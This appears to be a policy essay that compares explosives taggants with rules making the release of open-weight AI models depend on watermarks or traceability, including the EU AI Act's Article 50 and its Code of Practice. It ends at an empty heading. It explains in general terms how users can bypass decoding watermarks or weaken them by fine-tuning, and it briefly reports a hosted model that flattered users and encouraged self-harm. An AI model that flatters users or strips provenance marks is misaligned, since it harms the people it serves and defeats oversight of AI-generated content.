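# Should open model release be conditioned on traceability? The evidence from explosives taggants

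## Taggants, open-weight models and the meanings of traceability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. After releasing one, a developer cannot see what people do with the copies or recall them. Legislators have proposed, and in part enacted, rules that would make release depend on traceability. The developer would have to build in a mark that lets someone who finds a harmful output work out where it came from.

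Explosives makers faced a similar proposal in the 1970s. An identification taggant is a coded particle that a manufacturer mixes into an explosive so that investigators can recover it from bombing debris and trace the batch to its buyers. American engineers blew up tagged explosives to see what survived, and the United States twice declined to require taggants. Switzerland has required them since 1980, and its police have used them in real cases. Much of the evidence on marked models still comes from laboratory tests, so the explosives record is a useful second check on the reasoning about traceability.

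### How an identification taggant works

The leading design was a plastic chip from 3M. *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, describes the chip as an irregular flake about 0.4 mm across and 0.12 mm thick, with eight coloured layers whose order forms the code. Excluding colour pairings that are too hard to tell apart leaves about six million codes. One face glows under ultraviolet light and the other contains iron powder, so an investigator can look for chips with a lamp, lift them with a magnet and read them under a low-power microscope. A rival ceramic particle from Westinghouse survived the most powerful explosives better, but its basic form offered only about 3,000 codes, which manufacturers who changed the code with every batch would soon use up. The 3M chip was still the only thoroughly tested design when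 the National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) appeared. By then the company Microtrace was making it under the name Microtaggant.

The chip holds only a code, which has to be matched to sales records. If police recover chips from a bombed car, they read the colour sequence and give it to the manufacturer, whose records show which distributors bought that batch. The distributors then look up their own customers. This produces a list of last legal purchasers, meaning the last buyers of the batch who appear in sales records. The list does not include thieves or anyone to whom a buyer passed the material on. When OTA sent a questionnaire on taggants to about 950 members of a police chiefs' association, the covering explanation mistakenly stated that a taggant could identify the last legal purchaser, when it could only produce a list.

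Much of this system existed already. Since 1970 American manufacturers have printed a date-shift code on the cartridges of cap-sensitive high explosives such as dynamite, giving the maker, the product, and the day and work shift of manufacture. Police can use the code to trace a bomb they find before it goes off. According to the National Research Council, markings on packaging helped the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms carry out 240 traces in 1995. But the blast normally destroys both the cartridge and the code. A taggant that changed with every shift would preserve the same information through the explosion. Swiss taggants are less specific, because manufacturers change the code only every six months or every 150 tons, so a chip identifies a maker and a period.

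A detection taggant, by contrast, is an additive that gives off a distinctive vapour, which a sensor at an airport or a public building could pick up at concentrations of parts per trillion before the bomb exploded. The vapour does not vary from batch to batch, so an alarm would show that an explosive was present but not who had bought it. The Senate bill that OTA reviewed would have required both kinds of taggant, and the word "taggants" on its own can mean either kind in documents of the period.

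### The explosives that might carry one

Explosives differ in how easily they go off, and bombers use them in different proportions than miners do. A standard detonator reliably sets off a cap-sensitive explosive, such as dynamite. A blasting agent is a cheap bulk material, usually ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil (ANFO), that a detonator alone does not reliably set off. Blasters fire it with a booster, a smaller cap-sensitive charge. OTA put American consumption at about 4 billion pounds a year, of which 3.4 billion were blasting agents and only some 300 million were cap-sensitive. Gunpowders are another class, tiny by weight, which sport shooters buy to load their own ammunition and bombers use in pipe bombs.

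Gunpowders were the filler in about a third of bombs in 1978, and cap-sensitive explosives in nearly another third, according to federal figures that OTA averaged from two incomplete counts. Blasting agents accounted for less than 1%. The National Research Council found that blasting agents were still rare in American bombings two decades later but had become the material of choice for the most destructive attacks, including the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. A tagging rule that leaves out blasting agents therefore exempts 85% of the tonnage and avoids most of the expense, but it also exempts the main charge of the worst bombs.

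### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the weights yield a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one. A developer that runs the model on its own servers controls both the weights and the decoding, and can also filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. People who download the weights take over all of these controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can then switch off any filter outside the model, that they can change the model itself by fine-tuning (further training on new data, which alters the weights), and that no central party can monitor them.

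Mistakes in open-weight models also become permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting platform Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

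The same transfer of control defeats the usual kind of watermark. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal in generated content that a detector can read. On a hosted service, the developer typically adds it during decoding by using a secret key to favour certain tokens, and a detector with the key can later measure the bias. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that the service draws each token from an adjusted distribution, f(p, key), instead of the model's own distribution, p. Someone who holds the weights can draw directly from p and produce unmarked text.

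The alternative is a model-level watermark, which the developer builds into the weights so that p itself carries the signal and ordinary use produces marked text. With *OpenMarkX* (2025), a platform for such watermarks, the owner trains the signal in before release. The difficulty is durability, or how well the watermark survives later changes to the model such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the methods then available and found none that withstood all the common changes. Developers also do not appear to have adopted model-level watermarks. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most-downloaded 2025 language models of ten leading developers, and for several image and video generators, and found no mention of provenance techniques, though a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

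### Four meanings of traceability

Writers on AI use "traceability" and its near-synonym "provenance" to mean several different things. The November safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies "provenance" to models, whole systems and their outputs. Four meanings need separate names if traceability is to be a condition of release.

| Meaning | Question | What an investigator must have | Nearest explosives counterpart |
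|---|---|---|---|
| Origin detection | Did an AI make this content? | The content | Detection taggant and sensor |
| Model attribution | Which model made it? | The content, with reference samples or a watermark key | Taggant code for maker and product |
| Lineage attribution | Which released model does this model derive from? | The model, or at least the means to query it | Code or chemical signature in an ingredient |
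| Attribution to a person | Who ran the model? | Records that connect outputs or copies to people | List of last legal purchasers |

A positive result from origin detection, like one from a detection taggant, does not identify the person responsible. But a text detector is mostly used once the text is in circulation, whereas an explosives sensor is meant to stop a bomb. A planted mark also matters less for text than it did for explosives. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Without a watermark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Detectors for images and video are less reliable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these detectors lose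 accuracy when the generator, the subject matter or the route by which the file arrived changes. It concludes that a positive result may justify a closer look but cannot by itself establish source or authorship.

Model attribution is a stricter demand than telling AI text from human text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) points out that a company that can tell its own model's text from all other text can also tell it from human text. The reverse does not hold. In explosives, a code can identify the maker and the product, but so can ordinary chemistry, because a forensic chemist can work out which product dynamite residue came from. Text can similarly be attributed by its style. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. On texts from eight other developers,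 neither it nor Google's best performer got above 35%, and they usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, for Claude. A dedicated system described in *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached 74% when both the subject matter and the model version differed from those in its training.

An explosives manufacturer can give every shift's output its own code, which can narrow the search for who obtained the explosive. A model developer, as Gloaguen and colleagues note, generally releases a single fixed set of weights. Every downloader therefore receives the same mark, which can at most identify the release.

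Lineage attribution starts from a model instead of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as determining whether model X is a fine-tuned or distilled version of model Y, where distillation means training one model on another's outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways to do this, either by looking for a mark that the developer planted or by inferring the model's heritage without one. A model fingerprint is any trait, planted or natural, that lets someone recognise a model or its descendants.

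The nearest match to an open-weight model in explosives is an ingredient. A bomber can buy ammonium nitrate and mix a blasting agent himself, so the National Research Council considered whether the raw material should carry taggants. It also observed that each maker of ammonium nitrate pellets can recognise its own product by its chemical composition, a natural fingerprint. Mixtures complicate tracing in both fields. According to OTA, a brand of gunpowder may contain parts of several batches. Casper and colleagues report that methods for inferring a model's heritage have so far concentrated on models with a single parent and neglected merged ones.

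Attribution to a person depends more on records than on marks. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* bases its theory on a ledger, a log of prompts and responses that a provider can add to but not delete from. A company with such a log and a list of customers could match a suspect text to an account, much as a distributor matches a batch of explosives to its buyers. Nobody keeps a ledger for a model that runs on private machines. The closest substitute would be a hosting platform's record of who downloaded the weights. For a popular model, that record would grow by millions of entries a month, whereas OTA's worst case for one batch of high explosive was about a hundred names. The record would also miss every copy shared elsewhere.

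### A fraudulent letter from a fine-tuned model

Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on a bank's real letters, and uses it to write to a pensioner, who gives the letter to the police.

Origin detection would probably succeed, though less reliably than the headline figures suggest. No one has tested a detector on the private copy. Detection would be harder if the swindler drafted the letter and had the model polish it. On texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, the best model in Desai and colleagues' sample classified the prose correctly 81% of the time. Even a correct result would be of little help to the police, because people also write fraudulent letters without AI, and a bank may well use AI to write honest ones.

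Model attribution is awkward in this case because both the swindler's fine-tuned copy and its parent, the open-weight model it was made from, are correct answers to the question of which model wrote the letter. No reference collection contains the copy. The police might identify the parent, but fine-tuning has altered the evidence, and style is a poor guide to most open-weight models. If the parent were Kimi K3, the most likely guess would be Claude, and the police would go to Anthropic, whose logs would not contain the letter.

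A model-level watermark in the parent might serve them better. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested a recent one on two models in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. After compression or pruning (the deletion of less important weights), a detector recognised 85.6% to 94.8% of marked passages. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, it recognised 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on the other. Their passages were only 64 tokens long. A full letter would give a detector more text to analyse, but the swindler could also fine-tune for longer.

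Lineage attribution would require access to the swindler's private copy of the model, and the police have only a letter. If they seized the swindler's computer, comparing weights might well confirm the parent model, but by then they would have their suspect, and the model's ancestry would at most corroborate the case. The technique is more useful against a model that somebody posts on a hosting platform for others to commit fraud with, because investigators can download the model.

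Nothing in the letter identifies the person who ran the model, and even a perfect watermark would trace the text only to the released model. Desai and colleagues found that current models can also often identify human writers by their style. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine-learning conference. This works for people who have published a great deal. For writers whom Claude Opus 5.5 rated as entirely unfamiliar, it gave the right name less than 2% of the time, and the model wrote most of the swindler's letter anyway. If he had attacked the bank with tagged dynamite, detectives could have used the batch code and dealers' records to compile a list of buyers short enough to visit.

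### The argument for a release condition

A mark that someone can read is only the beginning of a case for requiring it. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The mark survives use. Enough of it remains after a blast, or after ordinary changes to a model and its output, for an investigator to read.
2. It leads to someone. Investigators can follow it to a person, or to a list of people short enough to check.
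3. Those it targets will not easily avoid it. Bombers will not simply turn to untagged material, nor swindlers to unmarked models.
4. It does no serious harm to the product. Tagged explosives stay stable and marked models stay good at their work.
5. It yields more than it costs. The crimes that it helps to solve or deter justify the expense to makers, users and the public.

If all five premises hold, a government has good reason to forbid the release of unmarked models. How much the argument relies on the premise that the mark leads to someone depends on the kind of traceability its supporter has in mind. A rule that promises to hold wrongdoers to account relies on it heavily, but a rule that aims only to let readers recognise machine-made text can do without it, and detection taggants are then the better comparison.

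OTA applied a joint test of this form in 1980, when it said a taggant programme was "only appropriate if all the conditions are met". The four conditions were that the programme be technically sound, be safe, have value for law enforcement, and have costs that were reasonable given that value. Technical soundness corresponds to survival, and safety to the premise about harm. Leading to someone and resisting evasion both fall under OTA's condition of value for law enforcement. They deserve separate treatment for models, because a mark could be very hard to remove and still not lead to anyone.

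OTA assumed that taggants worked and were safe when it assessed their cost and usefulness, and assumed that they were worth the money when it assessed their function and safety. Its favourable remarks about usefulness are therefore conditional and do not endorse the chips of 1980, which still reacted with one brand of smokeless powder and one booster material in high-temperature tests.

The National Research Council's later criteria are much the same, with additions such as the contamination of mined products, but the Council allowed that their weights might vary with a programme's goals. Weighting lets a strong result on one criterion make up for a weak result on another. This works poorly for the premises about survival, evasion and the link to a person, because their success rates multiply. Suppose that 70% of offenders leave the mark in place, that investigators can read it in 70% of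 those cases, and that the reading produces a useful name in 70% of what remains. The mark then helps in about a third of cases. If any of the three figures is zero, it helps in none. Weighting suits cost better, as OTA's own wording allows, because a large enough benefit can justify a large expense.

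## How the United States declined to require taggants and Switzerland required them

### The pilot programme

The American proposal began with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which had jurisdiction over most crimes involving high explosives. The bureau hired the Aerospace Corporation to develop taggants and find out whether manufacturers could add them during ordinary production. The pilot ran from 1977 to 1980, according to the National Academies. Four manufacturers (Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent) mixed 3M's taggant chips into 6.4 million pounds of packaged cap-sensitive explosives, about 2% of what the country used in a year. Blasters and miners fired the tagged dynamite and water gels in their normal work. Aerospace studied how to add the chips, keep the records, and recover and read the codes.

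According to the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), the gritty texture of Westinghouse's ceramic particles made some explosives more sensitive to impact unless the particles had a polyethylene coating, and the company withdrew early after a dispute over the limits of its liability.

Liability also affected how people interpreted the pilot's results. The manufacturers told OTA they believed the terms of the pilot relieved them of responsibility for any accidental explosion that taggants caused, which Aerospace disputed. They added that the tagged batches had received unusual care in the factory and had gone to a few selected distributors. Aerospace replied that the industry had designed the safety tests itself, and that several major firms had thought them thorough enough to sell tagged explosives through their normal channels. The pilot showed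 that factories could put chips into dynamite and that the trade could handle the product, but it did not include blasting agents or gunpowder.

### Senate bill S. 333

Senators proposed a requirement before the testing was finished. S. 333 would have made it unlawful to manufacture "any explosive material" without both an identification taggant and a detection taggant. Manufacturers and distributors would have had to record the distribution chain of each separately coded batch. The Treasury, the bureau's parent department, would have written the regulations and phased them in as tests ended and supplies of taggants grew. The bill covered gunpowder sold to consumers but not powder in factory-made ammunition. It would have applied to about 5 million of the roughly 20 million pounds of smokeless powder made for commercial use each year.

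Part of the argument over cost was about what the bill meant. Read literally, it applied even to blasting agents that a crew mixes on site and fires the same day, which OTA thought impracticable to tag. The explosives industry based its cost estimate on this literal reading. The bureau was planning a programme without ANFO, which makes up most of the tonnage, and its estimate was far lower.

At the hearings, representatives of explosives and gunpowder makers called legislation premature. They said that adding a foreign substance might make explosives unsafe, that the programme would be extremely costly and that it would do little to help the police. Supporters answered that the chips were inert, that costs could be kept down and that bombings were exceptionally hard to solve with existing methods.

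The two sides also read the same test results differently. Aerospace considered the work on dynamites, gels, slurries, emulsions and black powder sufficient to start tagging those products. The manufacturers wanted every test completed before Congress considered a law. After the taggants reacted with one smokeless powder and one booster material, some in the industry called them unsafe unless 3M redesigned them, and a redesign would have meant repeating all the earlier tests. Hercules, which made the powder, stopped work on combining it with taggants. An explosion at an Arkansas booster plant in 1979 must have hardened attitudes. The plant's owner blamed taggants but never established the link.

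OTA took a position between the two. It expected further development to last until 1983 and makers to be tagging all commercial explosives no earlier than late 1984. The bureau called these dates too pessimistic. It also insisted that investigators with reasonable training could read the chips at the scene of a bombing, whereas OTA expected them to need a laboratory.

The Institute of Makers of Explosives, the high-explosives trade association, had run its own recovery tests, which added to the contradictory results. By the 1990s, when it spoke to a committee of the National Academies, it supported detection taggants in plastic explosives and a national licence for buyers. It opposed identification taggants, and 3M's design in particular, because it expected safety risks, contaminated mine products, high costs and little benefit to the police. The gunpowder makers' association, the Sporting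 Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute, raised concerns about safety, manufacturing, distribution, ballistic performance and cost-effectiveness.

The National Rifle Association (NRA) represented the people who bought gunpowder. Neal Knox, the head of its lobbying arm, sat on the advisory panel for OTA's study, along with executives from Atlas, DuPont, Olin and the powder company Hodgdon, police officers, an FBI agent and a representative of airline pilots. OTA took sole responsibility for the conclusions. In the 1990s the NRA told the National Academies that it worried about safety, cost, possible damage to firearms and whether taggants would help the police at all, and it preferred technology that prevented bombings.

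### Congress ends the research

In April 1980 OTA gave Congress three options and said that its findings were consistent with any of them:

- Pass a law requiring taggants, with a procedure for deciding if and when the technology was ready. OTA warned that the Treasury might be the wrong body to make that decision, because its own bureau was developing the taggants.
- Defer legislation, encourage the bureau to continue development, and consider a law once the testing was complete.
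- Pass no law on taggants, and encourage the executive branch to look for other ways to improve the policing of bombers.

Congress passed no requirement and ended the bureau's research funding. The House Committee on Appropriations explained why in its report on the 1981 spending bill. Citing OTA's study in particular, it judged tagging technology "not sufficiently advanced to warrant either implementation or further research and development" (quoted in the National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders*, 1998).

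The evidence supported delaying a mandate. The chips had reacted with two products, testing on others had barely begun, and even the Aerospace Corporation did not consider tagged smokeless powder or cast boosters proven. But stopping the research did not follow from these facts, and was a political choice about whether taggants were worth pursuing. An unfinished technology is usually a reason to pay for more research, as OTA's second option would have done.

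It is harder to establish how much lobbying contributed to that choice. The manufacturers had argued at the hearings that legislation was premature, and the Appropriations Committee's explanation closely resembles their argument. The committee could have arrived at that explanation by yielding to pressure or by reading OTA's account of the tests. The documents show that the decision had a basis in the evidence and that the bill faced organised opposition, but they do not show that the opposition determined the outcome.

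Congress had stopped taggant research for lack of proof, which left little prospect of getting that proof. In 1998 the National Research Council knew of no federally funded research on taggants in explosives since the House committee's report, and it found that many questions about their compatibility with gunpowders were still open.

### The Swiss rule and its change of coding

Switzerland required taggants in the same year. Its explosives law dates from 25 March 1977 and the accompanying government order from 26 March 1980. Taggants were one part of a general tightening after the terrorist attacks in western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. The National Research Council describes the other measures. Explosives had to be stored in locked magazines or day boxes, a rule that cut the number of retailers from almost 300 to fewer than 50. Buyers had to take a course and pass an examination for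 a licence, which discouraged most farmers from using explosives. They also had to buy in their own canton, and records of each sale had to be kept for five years. Any later fall in Swiss bombings therefore has several possible causes besides the taggants.

The Swiss rule does not cover military explosives, fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate or the ammonium nitrate that crews turn into ANFO at the borehole. Whether it covers black powder is less clear, because the National Research Council's two 1998 reports differ. *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* lists black powder among the exemptions. According to the Council's separate study of gunpowders, which drew on information from two manufacturers, makers tag black powder for blasting, and only powder for shooting is exempt.

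At first, each Swiss manufacturer had to code every product and batch separately, so that a recovered chip would show the type of explosive and the place and date of manufacture. Manufacturers found this too difficult, and the authorities changed the system after two years. Each company then used a single code for all its products and replaced it every six months or after 150 tons, so the code could no longer distinguish one product from another. To partly compensate, the main explosives laboratory in Zurich receives samples of every type of explosive whenever a code changes, and keeps the samples and records for 15 years.

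Frequent code changes are awkward in black powder production, for example, because factories return surplus powder to an earlier stage, so material with an old code can end up in a new batch. Workers also have to clean the equipment thoroughly at each change. A Slovenian company that supplies Switzerland told the National Research Council that it burned rejected powder instead of reusing it, at some expense, to avoid mixing codes. The Swiss maker Poudrerie d'Aubonne took no special precautions and changed its code only every 15 metric tons, or about every four months.

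OTA's main plan for the United States assumed a new code for each shift's output of every product and size. Switzerland could not sustain a similar system of batch coding, even with only three manufacturers and a short list of products. American firms had one advantage, since they already kept records by shift for the date-shift codes on their packaging. But they would also have had to keep more codes apart on the production line, because they made a larger range of products.

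### The 1996 act and its exclusion of gunpowder

Congress considered taggants again after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and the Oklahoma City federal building in 1995. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 enabled the United States to ratify an international convention that requires a detection taggant in plastic and sheet explosives, but it ordered only a study of identification taggants.

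According to the National Academies' *Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials*, an interim report on that study, the Treasury had to examine both kinds of taggant, ways to make common chemicals useless for bombs, and controls on the sale of such chemicals. The bureau asked the National Research Council to help. The law excluded black and smokeless powder from the study, and a 1997 amendment required a separate study of those powders.

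The act itself excluded black and smokeless powder from the study, so the committee that carried it out did not make that choice. The pattern of bombings cannot explain the exclusion. The National Research Council counted the powders among the explosives that criminals used most often, and OTA had warned in 1980 that a programme without them would have limited value. Pressure from gun owners and powder makers, who objected to taggants, is a plausible explanation, though it remains an inference. This is the point in the American story where lobbying fits the facts better than evidence does. However, the NRA's representative told the National Academies that the association strongly supported an independent assessment of taggants, particularly for black and smokeless powder.

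The National Mining Association, whose industry used about 90% of American commercial explosives, opposed any broad requirement for identification taggants. Police did not all support such a requirement either. Two members of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's bomb squad agreed that taggants could offer another tool, but pointed out that a new law would not affect the large quantities of explosives already in public hands. They strongly preferred technology that detected bombs before they exploded.

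### The recommendations of 1998

The National Research Council's committee on high explosives made three recommendations about identification taggants:

1. The government should not require them "at the present time". Tagging was technically feasible, but the potential benefits did not appear to justify the costs.
2. A research programme should identify, evaluate and develop a taggant system that meets seven criteria, so that one is available if the threat rises. The criteria are safety in manufacture and use, effect on the explosive's performance, usefulness to law enforcement, environmental acceptability, freedom from contamination of mined products, cost, and applicability to all types of explosive.
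3. If the threat rises because bombers turn more often to packaged, cap-sensitive explosives, whether for the main charge or for the booster, and these bombs kill or injure people or do serious damage to property, the government should have those explosives tagged. It should use the best technology available, provided that this has met all the appropriate technical criteria.

The committee chose cap-sensitive explosives because they make up a small part of the market and because taggant chips in the booster of a large ANFO bomb might identify it without tagging billions of pounds of ammonium nitrate. No one yet knew whether enough chips would survive in a bomb that large, so the committee asked for tests.

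It gave the Swiss experience limited weight because the American market was several hundred times larger, with a wider range of products, and Switzerland had no comparable mining. According to the National Academies, Swiss makers had used chips in more than 50,000 tons of explosives over 12 years, about as much as American industry used in a week. This was evidence that the chips could work in some products, but not of how they would affect an American copper mine or cement works.

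The third recommendation sets no number of bombings or deaths at which tagging should begin. The National Research Council left it to policymakers to decide how serious the threat was. They would have had poor figures for that decision, because the FBI and the bureau published different counts of bombings and neither could supply sound data on where bombers got stolen commercial explosives. OTA had complained of similar gaps in 1980. The third recommendation also depends on the second, since a government that has not funded research will have no tested system to introduce when bombings increase.

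The separate committee on black and smokeless powder reached a similar conclusion in more cautious terms. The National Research Council reported that bombs filled with these powders killed fewer than ten people and injured about 100 each year, and that very few of the bombings were acts of terrorism. The committee advised against adding taggants to the powders at that time and recommended research. It said that a programme would be justified only if the bombings became frequent and severe enough, thorough tests had shown the taggants to be safe and effective, and the benefits to society outweighed the costs. If bombings increased or changed in type, it said, policymakers should consider taggants, better sales records or both, whereas the high-explosives committee had said that a programme should follow.

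Reported bombings with black and smokeless powder roughly doubled between 1979 and 1992, then levelled off at about 650 a year. Congress did not respond to that increase by requiring taggants, so there was little reason to expect that it would require them after another.

Both committees heard from industries that opposed taggants, and some of the industries' concerns, such as the contamination of mined products, appear among the criteria. But the committees explained their advice by weighing costs and technical uncertainty against the harm that bombs were doing, and readers can check that reasoning. The reasoning is weak on data, as the powder committee acknowledged that too little was known about either costs or benefits for a quantitative analysis. It judged that the case for taggants remained unproven, which is a weaker finding than that they would fail.

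### Since 1998

The United States still does not require identification taggants in commercial explosives. No federal inquiry since appears to have matched the scale of the 1980 and 1998 studies.

Article 18 of the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *SprstV* (2000), the Swiss government's explosives ordinance, still required explosives to contain a marking substance in the version in force on 1 January 2024. The substance must be evenly distributed and reliably reveal the explosive's origin and period of manufacture, even after the blast. The federal office for explosives must approve the substance and the dose, and it decides how the coding works. The ordinance does not prescribe 3M's design, and a Swiss company has made a similar chip. The ordinance requires the marking to identify a period of manufacture rather than a batch, which is consistent with the coarser coding adopted in the early 1980s.

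Microtrace, the American supplier, still uses the Swiss programme to advertise its product. Its sales page, *Forensic Explosives Marking for Post-Blast Identification and Liability Reduction*, says that the company's chips have supported the handling of Swiss commercial explosives for over 40 years. Microtrace also promises tracing to a lot number, which is finer than the six-month code that the National Research Council described.

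The Swiss have improved the records that a trace depends on. In 1998 the National Research Council observed that a lack of detailed sales records limited the value of Swiss taggants to the police. The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über explosionsgefährliche Stoffe* (2012), an amendment to the explosives ordinance, replaced the annex on marking and traceability. The new annex, modelled on European Union rules, requires a unique printed code on explosives and their smallest packages, except for bulk deliveries and items too small to label. Companies must be able to establish at any time who holds an explosive, and must keep the data for ten years after delivery. These record-keeping duties took effect in April 2015.

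The amendment did not change the taggant requirement, so Swiss explosives now carry two codes. The printed code can lead to a particular holder but rarely survives a blast, while the taggant chips match everything one manufacturer produced over several months.

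## Laws and proposals that make marking a condition of model release

A law on taggants can apply to the factory, which holds the explosive until a customer buys it, whereas a law on AI models could apply to the developer that trains the model, the company that builds a service on it, the website that hosts the weights for download, or anyone who later alters them. Since 2023, different legislators have chosen different targets, and the choice largely determines whether a law covers open-weight models.

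### A detector before release

Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues stated the condition most directly in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* (2023). Before releasing a general-purpose generative model for public use, an organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect the model's output. It would also have to give the public a tool that reports whether the model produced all or part of a given item of content. They argued that the requirement was technically feasible and would reduce the risks of new models in many fields. They left the method open, so a developer might watermark the output, or keep a private log of everything the model produced and search it for a match.

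The proposal requires model attribution, because each tool would detect the output of one model. Someone who only wanted to know whether a machine had written an essay would have to check every developer's tool, or use a service that queried them all. The proposal covers open-weight models in principle, since their developers also intend them for public use. Those developers could not rely on a log, so they would need a model-level watermark or a detector that recognises the model's style, which remains difficult for most open-weight models.

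California came close to enacting a similar rule in 2024. AB 3211, a bill by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have required providers of generative systems to embed provenance data in their output with an imperceptible watermark that was as hard to remove as possible, and to supply a decoder for it. The bill would also have barred hosting platforms from offering systems that placed no such watermark, which would have extended the rule to downloadable weights. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported it. Critics argued that nobody can make a watermark permanent when users control the model, so the bill might end the lawful hosting of open image generators. The Assembly passed the bill, but the session ended in August 2024 without a final Senate vote.

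### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing and some systems used in criminal investigations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the purpose as reducing deception, impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and helping people make informed decisions about what they see. Detecting that content was generated or manipulated by AI is enough for that purpose, and the article does not require the mark to show which model made the content.

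Article 50 works as a condition of release because, according to the guidelines, a provider must comply by the time it places the system on the market or puts it into service. Providers that charge nothing or are based outside the Union have the same duty. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, so the grace period has just ended.

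The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also arrived late. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now includes the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

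An open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 50. But the article applies to AI systems, not models, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. Weights are only a model until someone adds the software that turns them into a chatbot or an image generator. According to another firm, Reed Smith, the final guidelines distinguish open-source systems, which the article covers, from open-source components such as software, data and models. A developer that publishes only weights therefore has a good argument that it need not mark anything. A company must mark the output if it builds a public service on those weights, or if it retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name.

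Swiss explosives law has a similar limit. It exempts the ammonium nitrate that a crew turns into ANFO at the borehole. Someone who downloads model weights and runs them at home is in much the same position as that crew. The AI Act separately requires people who use an AI system to label deepfakes, but exempts purely personal, non-professional use.

### How the Code of Practice came to treat open weights

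Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that turns Article 50(2) into specific measures. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply, although signing is not conclusive evidence. The Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the group responsible for marking.

The first draft, of December 2025, went furthest on open weights. It would have had developers of open-weight models encode a mark in the weights, so that anyone who built on the model would inherit it. In March 2026, the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) dropped this requirement and only encouraged model developers to apply marking techniques at the model level. Bontcheva and colleagues explained that they had made voluntary the parts of the first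 draft that went beyond the Act's obligations. They did not list those parts, but the clause on weights was probably one of them, since the Act places the duty to mark on providers of systems.

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. It defines "encouraged" as voluntary and reserves the word for watermarking at the model level. It also uses "model watermarking" for a signal that a system introduces while generating content. The March draft had mentioned training as another stage at which a developer could embed the mark, but the final text gives no such example. The Code therefore does not clearly recommend a watermark in the weights, and a developer could follow the recommendation by publishing weights together with watermarking code, which a downloader can leave out.

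Providers of systems have firmer commitments. They must generally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so passages longer than 200 tokens need only a watermark, and very short texts need no mark. Signatories must also supply a detector, normally for free, but they may restrict the one for text watermarks to verified experts such as police, journalists and researchers, because it is less reliable. A signatory that stops providing its detector without replacing it, for example because it closes down, must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content. A taggant chip likewise becomes untraceable once the manufacturer's records are gone.

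Signatories must normally prohibit users, in their terms of use or documentation, from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata. Under the special rule for systems and models with free and open-source licences, they need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the metadata in place is good practice. The Code acknowledges that nobody can guarantee compliance downstream. It also relaxes the rules on protecting the secret signing key where a system runs locally, because the user's machine may have no safe place to store it.

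There is a reasonable case for this leniency, since a free licence lets people modify the software as they wish and a prohibition would do little to deter an anonymous downloader. The drawback is that the developer, the only person certain to handle the model before everyone else, has almost no part in keeping its output marked.

The kind of traceability also changed between drafts. Under the March draft, metadata would have included an identifier and directions to the provider's detector, and images, audio and video would have carried a second watermark that anyone could read, indicating who provided the detector. The final measure on metadata requires only a record that AI generated or manipulated the content. It encourages naming the system, the company and the time, and makes naming the model optional. Investigators will often learn more than the required metadata shows, because each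 signatory's detector reports whether that signatory's system made the content, so a positive result from Google's detector would identify Google as the provider.

### California's rule for hosting platforms

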